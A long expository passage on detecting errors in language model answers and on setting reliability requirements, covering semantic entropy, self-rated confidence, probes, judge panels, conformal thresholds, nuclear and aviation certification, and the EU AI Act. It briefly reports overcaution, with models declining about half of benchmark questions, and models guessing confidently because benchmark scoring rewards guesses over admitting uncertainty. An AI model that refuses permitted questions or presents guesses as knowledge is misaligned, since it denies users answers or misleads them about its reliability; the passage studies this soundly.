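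The software puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A language model then sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Finally, the software calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

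semantic entropy = - sum over all groups of P(group) × ln P(group)

P(group) is the probability that the model gives an answer with that group's meaning. If the provider doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, the share of sampled answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose a pharmacist's assistant answers a question about a maximum dose ten times. Seven answers say 20 mg, two say 40 mg and one says 10 mg. The entropy is

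-(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten matching answers would score 0, and ten different ones would score ln 10, or about 2.30. A deployer who sets the threshold at 0.5 would send this question to a person.

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, which can differ from how doubtful the leading answer is. An even split between two doses has an entropy of 0.69, lower than that of the 7-2-1 split, although each dose has only half the answers and the leading answer in the 7-2-1 split has 70%.

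### Results in 2024 and on newer models

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, life sciences, general knowledge and school mathematics, using open models of the time such as Llama 2. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy that treats every wording as a different answer reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.687. Semantic entropy also needs no examples of past errors to learn from.

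The tests were harder than some real uses because the researchers withheld the source passages that accompany some of the questions. They did this because newer models made too few mistakes when given the passages. A hospital AI assistant that looks up answers in a drug manual would probably make different kinds of errors.

Later results are mostly lower and vary a lot between question sets. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.75 for semantic entropy on GPT-4.1 across four question sets. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) reports 0.56 to 0.88 for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, and the simpler entropy over wordings did better than semantic entropy in some tests.

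Part of the trouble comes from the grouping step. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the exact day a television service launched and others gave only the year. The software put them in separate groups and so wrongly flagged the question. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) found an average AUROC of 0.610 over 18 combinations of model and dataset, and raised it to 0.726 by changing the test for whether two answers match.

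A cruder check has been tried on more recent models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four leading models answer each of 4,326 short factual questions twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and the system declined to answer if they weren't. The published scores imply these results, as shares of all questions:

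| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For three of the four models, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers, which is a lot for a check that needs only one extra answer and a comparison. But a quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave were wrong, and in most of those cases it had given the same wrong answer twice.

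### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, all ten go into one group and the entropy is 0, the same as for a right answer given ten times. Taking more samples doesn't help, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot catch errors a model has learned from its training data.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that appeared in every sample from those that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For the repeated errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, often worse than guessing.

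This scoring can produce an AUROC below 0.5. Suppose every repeated error gets a suspicion score of 0, and so do 60% of the right answers. A repeated error then ties with 60% of the right answers and looks less suspicious than the other 40%. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. If that continues, semantic entropy will catch a shrinking share of errors as models improve. For example, if it caught 90% of varying errors and no repeated ones, it would catch 72% of all errors when four-fifths of them were varying, but 18% when one-fifth were.

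In a long answer, a model that has invented a hospital admission may go on to invent a date for it that fits what it has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on such follow-on inventions than on the first one, although the follow-on inventions were almost four times as common. The models tested had at most eight billion parameters.

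### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, since it takes one extra question and works with any model. It is often weak, as the Princeton tests of agents showed. On one dataset in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.58 and semantic entropy had 0.70. On another, both were close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

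Asking a model about something other than its confidence may help detect wrong answers. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models attempt 38 tasks, from coding to recognising emotions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other qualities, including the effort the task took and its own ability. In most settings, the effort and ability ratings separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the confidence ratings did. Effort ratings worked best on tasks that needed reasoning, while confidence and ability ratings were more useful on tasks that needed factual recall.

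On average, the best of the seven ratings had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence. This overstates the gain, because the best rating was picked afterwards from a list that included confidence, so it could never do worse than confidence. Better ways of asking about confidence also closed the gap for some models. For GPT-5.2 mini, asking for four guesses with a probability for each gave an AUROC of 0.89, the same as for self-rated ability.

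Models do not always use their own ratings well when deciding whether to answer. In a further experiment on the harder tasks, the models rated themselves first and could then decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline after rating its confidence, effort and ability, it got 42% of the answers it gave right, so most were still wrong. Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever declined, even though its ratings contained useful information, and its success rate stayed at about 53%. For a model like this, it would be better to have separate software read the ratings and apply a threshold for withholding answers.

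Small models have more trouble than larger ones judging their own answers in advance. Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RPRA*, asked models to predict how a judge would grade their answers, and the smaller ones typically did no better than guessing. Giving them a "report card" with their most common grade on each kind of question greatly improved their predictions. But a model can use the card just by repeating the usual grade, which doesn't identify the unusual failures.

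### Probes and second models

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues compared probes with other detectors on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
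| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, same kind of questions as in training | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, other questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe with a second model, other questions | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Probes are much better than semantic entropy at finding errors that a model repeats, but they need labelled examples of right and wrong answers and lose accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

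The last row adds a probe on a second model that reads the first model's answer. This works because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. In one test, a probe on the second model alone did better (0.87) than a probe on the model that wrote the answer (0.83). A hospital that buys a closed model could therefore have an open model read the answers and probe the open model instead.

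A simpler method is to ask the second model for a verdict, or to ask several models and take a vote. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that the majority vote of 5 to 17 model judges was wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks record people's preferences, so a "wrong" vote on them may only be a difference in taste. On HaluEval, where the judges look for invented content, the vote was wrong 19% of the time.

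The judges can also agree on a wrong verdict, because models with similar training can share a bias. Ba and colleagues built a risk score from the judges' uncertainty, how far they departed from what the rest of the panel would predict, and their sensitivity to changes such as swapping the order of the answers. Accepting only the lowest-risk half of HaluEval verdicts reduced the error rate to about 8%, but the other half would need another check.

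### Why models guess instead of declining

These detectors would be less necessary if models declined to answer when they were unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scoring rules encourage them to guess instead. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the paper reviewed worked this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose training methods and models, so they favour models that guess.

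Two OpenAI models show the effect on the factual questions in the 2026 paper. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty of just 0.09 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question, and charging t/(1 - t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

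p - (1 - p) × t/(1 - t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75% a wrong answer costs three points, and at 90% it costs nine. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because few developers pay attention to separate tests of hallucination.

The experiment with two answers per question supports part of the argument. Under ordinary scoring, the consistency check lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer would have had a reason to leave it out. When the questions stated a penalty, the check improved every model's score. But the experiment only tested how scoring ranks a finished system, not whether developers would train more cautious models if the benchmarks changed.

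When told the penalty for a wrong answer, the four models declined more often as it rose, but still not often enough. At three or nine points per error, each would have scored higher by declining every question.

Smaller models may not respond to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" increased abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models were reacting to the wording, so a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing the risk.

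Training can change this behaviour more directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But too much caution makes a model less useful. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026). If a benefits office had to answer half its letters by hand, it might well decide that the system wasn't worth running.

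### From a detector to a requirement

For a detector, as for an assessor, the error rate among the answers it clears matters more to a buyer than its AUROC. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and the detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. A person then reviews 135 answers, 40 wrong and 95 right. The buyer accepts the other 865 without review, and 10 of them (1.2%) are wrong.

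The detector has cut the error rate among unreviewed answers from 5% to 1.2%, but a reviewer must check about one answer in seven. The final error rate also depends on how many of the 40 flagged errors the reviewer corrects.

This is a much better detector than most of those above. If scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93. The table shows what weaker detectors would do if they also flagged 10% of right answers.

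| AUROC | Wrong answers flagged, out of 50 | Answers to review | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 12 | 107 | 4.3% |
| 0.79 | 22 | 117 | 3.2% |
| 0.93 | 40 | 135 | 1.2% |

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 in its original evaluation. A detector at that level would leave more than half of the errors among the accepted answers. At 0.65, which is typical of several results on newer models, the detector would hardly be worth the reviewers' time.

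A buyer also needs to know how many errors the provider tested the detector on. If it caught 40 out of 50, its estimated detection rate is 80%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%. At 66%, about 17 wrong answers would get through instead of 10, and the error rate among accepted answers would be close to 2%. A requirement could therefore limit both the error rate among accepted answers and the share of answers sent for review, and apply the first limit to the upper end of the estimated range for that error rate.

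### What a conformal threshold guarantees

The deployer still has to decide how suspicious an answer must look before a person reviews it. Conformal methods set that threshold from past cases, with a guarantee that holds however good or bad the detector is. Researchers have applied these methods to language models that can decline to answer, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tests the simplest version on agents that operate a computer.

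Suppose a benefits office has collected 99 answers that its staff found to be wrong. It gives each one a suspicion score and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A person then reviews every answer that scores at or above the threshold. If the next wrong answer comes from the same source as the first 99, it is equally likely to fall into any of 100 places in the ranking of their scores. Only ten of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of missing the error is at most 10%.

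With *n* past errors and a permitted miss rate of *a*, the threshold is the *k*th-lowest score, where *k* is *a* × (*n* + 1) rounded down. Since *k* must be at least 1, a 1% miss rate requires at least 99 past errors, and a 0.1% rate requires at least 999. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, staff would have to grade about 20,000 answers to find 999 errors.

The guarantee limits only the share of errors the detector misses, not how many right answers go to review, so a useless detector can satisfy it by flagging nearly everything. Semantic entropy could do this if more than a tenth of past errors were ones the model repeats every time. The tenth-lowest score would then be 0, and the office would have to review every answer.

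The 10% is also an average over similar cases. Suppose four-fifths of the errors concern letters in English and the rest concern translated letters. A detector that misses 2.5% of the first group and 40% of the second still misses 10% overall. People who write in another language would get much less protection than the 10% figure implies. The office can set a separate threshold for each group, but only if it has enough past errors from each.

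The share of errors that the threshold misses also depends on which 99 errors the office happened to collect, because the guarantee holds only on average over all the sets it might have collected. For about 6% of such sets, the threshold would miss more than 15% of errors.

The guaranteed miss rate no longer holds after a distribution shift, because the new errors don't resemble the old ones. This can happen even when a model improves. Suppose a model makes 100 errors a month and the detector catches 90. The provider then releases an update that eliminates 60 of the errors the detector used to catch. The detector still misses 10 errors a month, but now out of 40, so its miss rate has risen from the promised 10% to 25%.

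In Moon's experiments, a threshold set by a non-conformal method did not carry over from one collection of trivia questions to another, where it did worse than simply offering the model the option to abstain. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) advises deployers to reset entropy thresholds with cases from their own field.

An office that checks only the flagged answers won't notice such a shift, because the missed errors are all among the answers it accepted. It also has to check a fairly large random sample of the accepted answers. If 10 of 865 accepted answers were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about 29% of the time.

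## How nuclear and aviation safety rules ask for proof

A benefits office that samples its accepted answers may find that about 1% of them are wrong. The failure rates allowed for reactor shutdown systems and airliner controls are far lower. Engineers in those industries have argued for decades about how to show that software meets these limits, and what to accept if nobody can.

### The failure rates in the standards

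IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It ranks safety functions at four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only occasionally, the level limits the probability of dangerous failure on demand, which Zhao describes as the probability that the system cannot perform its safety function when needed. For a function in constant use, the level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

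The table gives the range for each level and the amount of failure-free testing needed to establish the looser end of that range at 95% confidence, according to the zero-failure bound.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 340 years |
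| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 34,000 years |

Aviation's best-known target is that a critical system on an airliner should have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This is stricter than the highest failure rate that SIL 4 allows, and showing that a system meets it would take about 340,000 years of operation without such a failure.

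The target is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that even if a system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An airliner has many critical systems, and if ten of them each only just met the target, the chance would be about 63%.

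Some requirements are even stricter. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in a trillion hours. Their later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), describes a proposed British reactor that needed a protection system that would fail on at most one demand in a billion. Twenty years earlier, the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor had been one in ten million.

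### Why testing alone cannot reach them

Two papers from 1993, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argued that no practical amount of testing could establish such rates for complex software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Seeing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that budgets rarely allowed for more than ten copies.

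Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should believe after watching a system run for t0 hours without a failure. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t0 / (t0 + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 99% chance of running another ten without failure, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours has to observe a billion first. A strong prior belief that the system is reliable would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on that belief. In one example, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours has to believe the system is that reliable before testing begins.

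Fixing faults as they appear isn't enough to reach the required reliability, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first and the rest take much longer to find. In test data from a command-and-control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that making the expected time to the next failure 3.6 times longer took almost 12 times as much testing in total. Butler and Finelli extended the trends for six experimental programs and estimated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug that had to be fixed for each program to meet the flight target.

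A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs its own long test. This is a particular problem for language models because the usual fix is more training, which can change answers unrelated to the original fault.

Language models are easier to test than flight controls in one respect. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day could meet their target after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls take ten inputs a second, so testing them can't go much faster than real use. A model that reads a clinic's letters is more like the system with one input a day, and its provider can run thousands of copies at once. A service that answers a billion requests a day produces in three days the three billion answers needed to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

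The difficulty is then grading the answers. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct, could be trusted. At five minutes each, 30,000 medical answers would take a specialist 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. An automated judge would be much faster. But if it wrongly failed one good answer in 1,000, it would report about 30 false failures even for a perfect model, and if it missed the same errors the model makes, a test with no recorded failures would show very little about the model's reliability.

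The models in the HIP-LLM study had estimated success rates too low for any of this to matter. HIP-LLM is the method Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used when they varied the mix of reading questions. Their full study also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on coding problems.

In the study's default mix, about 15% of tasks were coding and the rest reading. Weighting the published scores by that mix gives GPT-4o about a 68% chance of succeeding on the next task, and the other three models 80% to 81%. SIL 1, the loosest level, requires success on more than 90% of demands. If the tasks are independent, the chance of completing ten in a row is about 2% for GPT-4o and 10% to 12% for the others.

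The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because SILs count only dangerous failures, and a wrong answer about a reading passage isn't dangerous. Newer models also do better on many tasks. The leading model in Google DeepMind's test of elementary questions failed on 2.2% of single attempts, which would fall within SIL 1 if each question counted as a demand. But neither set of tests covers agents, whose early mistakes can affect later steps.

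HIP-LLM also lets an assessor enter prior beliefs as a range. In one example, the assessor thinks the success rate is between 80% and 90%, with about as much confidence as 30 to 100 past observations would justify. The method then reports a range of estimates instead of a single one. This is a sensible way to handle vague opinions, but a belief equivalent to 100 observations adds very little support to a claim that needs 30,000 observations.

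### What regulators accept in place of a test

Regulators have certified a great deal of software without statistical proof. They rely on a controlled development process, simple designs, independent backup channels and restricted conditions of use, usually in combination.

Aviation relies heavily on the development process as evidence that software is safe. The one-in-a-billion requirement that Littlewood and Strigini quote excluded software faults. DO-178, the industry's guidance on airborne software, set no error rate for software because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating one. Instead, it described good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini described this position as requiring a very low failure rate while accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority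 admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

A good development process is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. Suppose a company has used the same method on n products and all of them met the target. If we start with no prior opinion, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves about an 8% chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" in 2011 that users of IEC 61508 still had no agreed view of how reliable a system is if its developers followed the practices for its safety integrity level (SIL). According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly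 demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The provider of a general-purpose model can document how it trained and tested the model, but this gives much less evidence than is available for aviation software. The provider can't trace each behaviour to a written requirement, as a conventional developer is supposed to, and each new model may differ from the last in ways that nobody fully understands. The deployer usually sees even less of the development process.

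Simplicity is even harder for general-purpose AI to achieve. A reactor protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system, so engineers can examine all of it. They can also change one small part at a time and keep each version in service long enough to build up an operating record. A large language model has billions of numerical weights, and nobody can show by inspecting them that the model has no dangerous faults.

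However, a deployer can put simple software around the model. For example, a pharmacy could add a rule that blocks any dose above the printed maximum. A regulator could assess that rule separately, but the rule would not stop a dose that is below the maximum and still wrong for the patient.

Backup channels look like the most promising substitute, because small probabilities multiply. Butler and Finelli take three versions of a program, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any run. The system acts on the majority verdict, so it fails only if at least two versions fail together. If failures are independent, the chance of that is about

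3 × (10^-6)^2 = 3 × 10^-12

per run, or about one in 100 million per hour at one run a second. Without independence, the hourly chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

It is very hard to show that software versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions should fail together about once in several billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and the system would look hundreds of times safer than it is.

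Experiments suggest the worry is justified. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too.

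Experiments cited by Pan and colleagues suggest the same is true of a second language model that checks the first. A completely different kind of backup is more convincing. Draft guidance for Britain's nuclear industry, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, never credited safety-critical software with a failure rate lower than one in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed one in ten million, the remaining factor of 1,000 had to come from something else, such as a separate hardwired shutdown system.

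A general-purpose model could have a backup like this if a wrong action has a clear physical or numerical sign, such as excessive pressure or an overdrawn account. A backup that catches misleading summaries of a patient's history is much harder to provide, because it would have to do much of the model's job to recognise them reliably.

The remaining option is to restrict use, which a deployer can do however the model works internally. The deployer could accept only one type of form, exclude children's doses, and let the model recommend but not act. Each restriction reduces the number of situations a test has to cover, but also removes some of the generality that made the model attractive. A model that accepts any question, however it is worded, remains very difficult to assess against any of these levels.

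### What aviation regulators propose for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done much to adapt these ideas to machine learning, but its rules are still proposals. It published the first proposal in November 2025, partly to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026 and EASA had not responded to the comments by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

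In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) divides AI systems into four levels. A Level 0 system processes information in the background, and a Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system can act automatically under human oversight. A Level 3 system operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

The first proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it also applies only to systems that learn from data by supervised or unsupervised methods, and that a later extension will cover generative AI. Today's general-purpose language models therefore fall outside it.

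In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a non-binding concept paper that adds Level 3 and more kinds of AI. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on its opening chapters, reports that the paper covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their functions may be. The paper covers only systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts, and treats artificial general intelligence as beyond what anyone can currently certify. A general-purpose model might therefore qualify as part of a system with a narrow job, but not as an all-purpose assistant in the cockpit.

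EASA replaces the traditional process with what it calls learning assurance. A developer defines the conditions in which the system will work, shows that its data represent those conditions, and then shows that the system performs well on cases it has not seen. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the defined conditions as a substitute for tracing each output to a requirement.

This is realistic for a network that recognises runways, because its developer chose the images. A company that buys access to a language model usually has neither the training data nor a full account of how the provider selected it. The company can still test the model thoroughly on its own task, but learning assurance requires more than testing.

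According to EASA's conference paper, a tool used on the ground may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. On that basis, a maintenance firm might use a language model to draft reports. Safety would then depend on how well people check the drafts, and the volunteers in the 2024 Nature study missed many errors.

EASA insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". This is reasonable for aviation, which is already very safe, but less obviously right for work that people now do badly.

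### The self-driving route

Developers of self-driving cars can't prove in advance that their systems are safe. They have generally started with a trained person behind the wheel, then removed the driver in a limited area, and expanded the area as the safety record improved. As evidence, they compare the cars' rates of crashes, injuries or deaths per mile with those of human drivers.

US roads have a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below one per 100 million. With 1,000 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year, that would take six years.

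Rates of less severe harm can be estimated sooner because such harm is more frequent. Suppose human drivers on the same roads have one injury crash per million miles, and the fleet has 20 in its first year, over 50 million miles. At 95% confidence, the fleet's rate is below about 0.6 per million miles, which is good evidence that it causes fewer injuries than human drivers. Concluding that it also causes fewer deaths would require a further assumption, because fatal crashes may have different causes.

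The comparison also has to be with drivers in similar conditions. A fleet that stays on dry city streets should be compared with people driving on those streets, not with a national average that includes icy roads and motorways. Pan and colleagues add that incident reports can help to classify causes, but that calculating an incident rate also requires a record of exposure, such as miles driven.

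A hospital could release a general-purpose model in stages too. It might first run in the background with nobody acting on its answers, then make suggestions to doctors, and only later handle routine cases alone. This would produce the realistic test cases that a laboratory lacks.

But a crash is hard to miss, whereas a wrong letter or a missed drug interaction may go unnoticed. Few hospitals or benefits offices know how often their own staff make such mistakes, so they would have to measure that first. And if the provider replaces the model every few months, the record may never grow long enough to show how often rare failures happen. Car makers also update their software, but they control the updates.

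### An absolute target, or better than people

The best argument for comparing a system with humans is the harm that waiting can cause. Littlewood and Strigini, who are strict about software, accepted this argument for robotic surgery. Surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk and might also operate where no surgeon could.

If a health service saw 100,000 dangerous drug combinations a year, and doctors missed 4% of them while a model missed 1%, using the model would cut the number missed from 4,000 to 1,000. Each year spent waiting until someone could show a miss rate of one in 10,000 would mean 3,000 extra misses.

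Such a standard is also testable. If the model missed four combinations in a representative test of 400, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence would be about 2.3%, below the doctors' 4%. Showing that the model meets the absolute target would take about 30,000 cases without a miss.

There are good reasons not to apply this everywhere. A fault in a model can simultaneously affect every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's misconception affects only that doctor's patients. An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt. The 1,000 misses might include many that any doctor would have caught, or fall mostly on patients who write in another language.

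The meaning of "no worse than before" isn't always clear. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of a new alarm that warns an operator of danger. It might miss fewer real emergencies but give more false alarms, and whether it makes the plant safer depends on how operators respond.

Where the existing system is already extremely safe, the two standards are nearly the same. Doing as well as today's airliners, with their crews and backup systems, means coming close to the absolute target. Neither the one-in-a-billion figure for flight controls nor the error rate of a clinic where people make mistakes every day is therefore a good guide for the other setting.

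According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, under EASA's concept paper a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its risk would otherwise require. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and every system would still have to meet a minimum level.

A similar approach seems right for general-purpose models. If staff error rates are known and each mistake harms one person, there is a strong case for using a model that does better than staff for every large group it serves. If one fault could harm thousands before anyone noticed, a better average is not enough. The deployer would also need a backup that does not depend on the model, or a limit on how many cases the model handles before someone checks the results. Littlewood and Strigini suggested accepting less stringent requirements early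 in a system's life in some cases, provided everyone treats this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, not one that the technical evidence has settled.

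## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act leaves much of the decision about acceptable risk to the companies that sell AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems must set performance thresholds, test against them before sale, and tell buyers how accurate the system is. The Act contains no maximum error rate for any use. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply because the EU postponed them in July.

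### Which uses are high-risk, and from when

A system can be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. In the 2024 text published by the Council of the EU, the list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It includes software that marks exams, ranks job applicants, assesses claims for public benefits or sorts emergency calls. A system can also be high-risk if product safety law requires an outside safety assessment of the system itself, as with some medical software, or of a product, such as a lift, in which it is a safety component.

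A system on the list is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A benefits office could argue that this exemption covers a model that summarises claimants' letters. It would be much harder to argue that it covers a model that recommends rejecting a claim. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

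The legal category leaves out some uses where errors can do serious harm. Zhao's billing assistant is not on the list, although bad advice could cost a customer a lot of money. Aviation is mostly outside the Act because it has its own safety law.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for uses on the list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

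Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling units of the same system. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change.

### Testing and accuracy figures

Article 9 of the European Commission's amended text requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and judge the remaining risk "acceptable". Before sale, it must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

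As in Zhao's acceptance test for the billing assistant, the provider can't choose a threshold after the test to fit the result. But Article 9 does not specify how strict the threshold should be, how many cases the test needs or how much confidence the result should give. A provider that tolerated failures in 10% of cases would need 29 tests without a failure to support its claim, while one that tolerated 1% would need 299. Both would have set a threshold beforehand, so a regulator who objected to the 10% would have to argue that it was not appropriate to the system's purpose.

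Article 10 offers some protection against distribution shift. It requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system.

Article 15 in the Commission's text requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could change those figures and, "when appropriate", performance for particular groups of people.

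The provider chooses the accuracy metric, and that choice matters a lot when serious cases are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emergency calls are life-threatening. Software that ranks every call as routine is 95% accurate but misses all 50. Regulators would probably reject it, but overall accuracy can also make a mediocre product look good. An ambulance service needs to know what share of life-threatening calls the software misses, and neither article specifically requires that figure.

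The instructions also do not have to state how many test cases a figure is based on. Test reports go in the technical documentation, which authorities can demand but buyers have no general right to see.

### Human oversight and monitoring

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override them and stop them. Providers must also enable these people to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

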